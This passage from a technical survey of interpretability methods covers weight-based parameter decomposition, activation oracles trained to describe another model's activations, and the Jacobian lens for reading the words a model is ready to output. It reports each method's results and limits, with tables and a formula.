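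The researchers applied the method to all 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The resulting decomposition uses about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 matter for any one token. When the researchers scaled each piece by its estimated importance, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.99. This increase is substantial, because the original model had already reached a loss of 2.99 after about 9% of its training. The decomposition also broke down under a more thorough search for damaging combinations.

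With the same number of active units, the method preserved the model's predictions better than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders trained in the usual way, but this advantage disappeared when all three had the same training goal. Its clearer benefit is that it reduces feature splitting. When eight times as many pieces were available, the number it used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used almost every extra feature.

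The method can also break attention into pieces. In one layer, a query-side piece and a key-side piece together make several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query-side piece greatly reduced that attention, while removing other pieces had little effect. A graph with one node per head would split this one mechanism across several nodes.

The most useful result for circuit tracing in general comes from the sentence "The princess lost her crown." The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues built two graphs for this prediction. They made one robust to the most damaging removals and required the other only to work with everything outside it switched off. This is the probability of "her" under three tests:

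| What happens to the pieces outside the graph | Graph with 6 pieces | Graph with 150 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Weakened at random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Weakened so as to do the most damage | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The small graph offers a convincing explanation. One path carries the information that a princess is female, and another recognises "lost" as a verb that a pronoun may follow. Both paths also appear in the large graph, so the explanation is not wrong. But the six pieces do nothing to suppress the parts of the model that would predict other words. The small graph predicts "her" more confidently than the model itself does, which suggests that it leaves out opposing influences. Pruned graphs from other methods could have the same flaw.

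The large graph is more faithful, but the researchers did not try to explain it fully. A single pronoun in a tiny model involves 150 pieces, and the gradients connecting them may hold only for that prompt. Parameter decomposition greatly reduces the mismatch between proxy and original and includes attention in the explanation, but people still have to do as much work to interpret the result.

Weight decomposition also still needs to scale much further. The largest model reached by 2026 appears to be Qwen3-8B, on which *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) demonstrates a variant of the method. Qwen3-8B is more than 100 times as large as the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, but the two results are not directly comparable. Cao and colleagues tie each piece to the activation features that it reads or writes, and train it to reconstruct what happens at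 the weight matrix under study. This makes training easier to scale, but the explanation again depends on learned features, and a good match at one matrix does not guarantee the right effect on the model's output.

### Asking another model what an activation means

An analyst may not need a circuit. For example, someone reviewing the record of an agent's work may first need to establish whether the model detected a suspicious instruction in a web page, not how it did so.

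Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. In one example, a model plays the game Taboo, giving hints about the word "tree" without saying it, and the oracle identifies both the secret word and the model's aim in the game. Oracles trained on narrow tasks often worked on quite different tasks, and adding more kinds of training data improved them further.

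The source of an oracle's answer is hard to identify. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. If the hints mention leaves and bark, for example, an oracle that recovers them could guess "tree" without detecting the word in the model. The paper also finds problems with the standard training data and with the task of predicting nearby text. It tries several improvements, including using activations from more layers and token positions.

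Oracles don't require building a graph, and they can answer questions about concepts that have no single feature. But an oracle is another trained model, and its answers are not part of the computation they describe. A fluent answer can still be wrong, so an analyst should treat each one as a hypothesis to test.

### Finding the words a model is ready to say

The Jacobian lens produces a more restricted result, a ranked list of words, but its link to the model's behaviour is easier to check. Anthropic published the method on 6 July 2026 in the paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, along with a summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models*.

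For each layer, the researchers measure how small changes in the residual stream affect the final layer, at the same position and all later ones. They average these effects over 1,000 texts:

$$J_{\ell} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. To read an activation, the method multiplies it by $J_{\ell}$ and converts the result into token scores, as the model does at its last layer. The top tokens are those that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. Averaging separates this general tendency from the activation's effects in any one text.

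When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy an unrelated sentence while silently working out $3^2 - 2$, the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" in successively later layers. Neither number appeared in the copied sentence.

The researchers also tested whether the model uses what the lens finds. They asked it to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they exchanged the representation of its choice for that of another item. They compared three ways of representing the items:

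| What the researchers exchanged | New item among the top five answers |
|---|---|
| The lens's own directions for the two words | 88% |
| The part of the full concept representation that the lens captures | 59% |
| The rest of the representation | 5% |

The part the lens captured accounted for only about 6% to 7% of the variation in the concept representations, but it largely determined what the model reported. This is strong evidence that the model uses this part when it names a concept.

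The lens provides much weaker evidence about everything else the model computes. The part of the activations that it can describe with a few words never accounts for more than 10% of their variation. The basic version only covers concepts that fit in one token, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. In one experiment, the model correctly continued a passage in the past tense, but "past" appeared in the lens only when the researchers had asked about the tense. The model may therefore be using a concept even if it doesn't appear in the lens's output.

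For a model with the dimensions of Qwen3-8B, a lens with one matrix per layer would have about 600 million parameters, compared with 94 billion for the cross-layer transcoder described earlier. Long inputs are also a much smaller problem for the lens than for a graph, because the number of readouts grows only in proportion to the length of the text. People still have to interpret the readouts, but they can search thousands of positions for a particular word.

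In the arithmetic example, the lens shows that the model represented "nine" before "seven", but not which components squared the 3 or how it subtracted the 2. Replacing "nine" with another number could show that the later answer depends on it, but not the steps in between. An analyst could use the lens to find the few positions in a long text where an important concept appears, then build an attribution graph for those positions.
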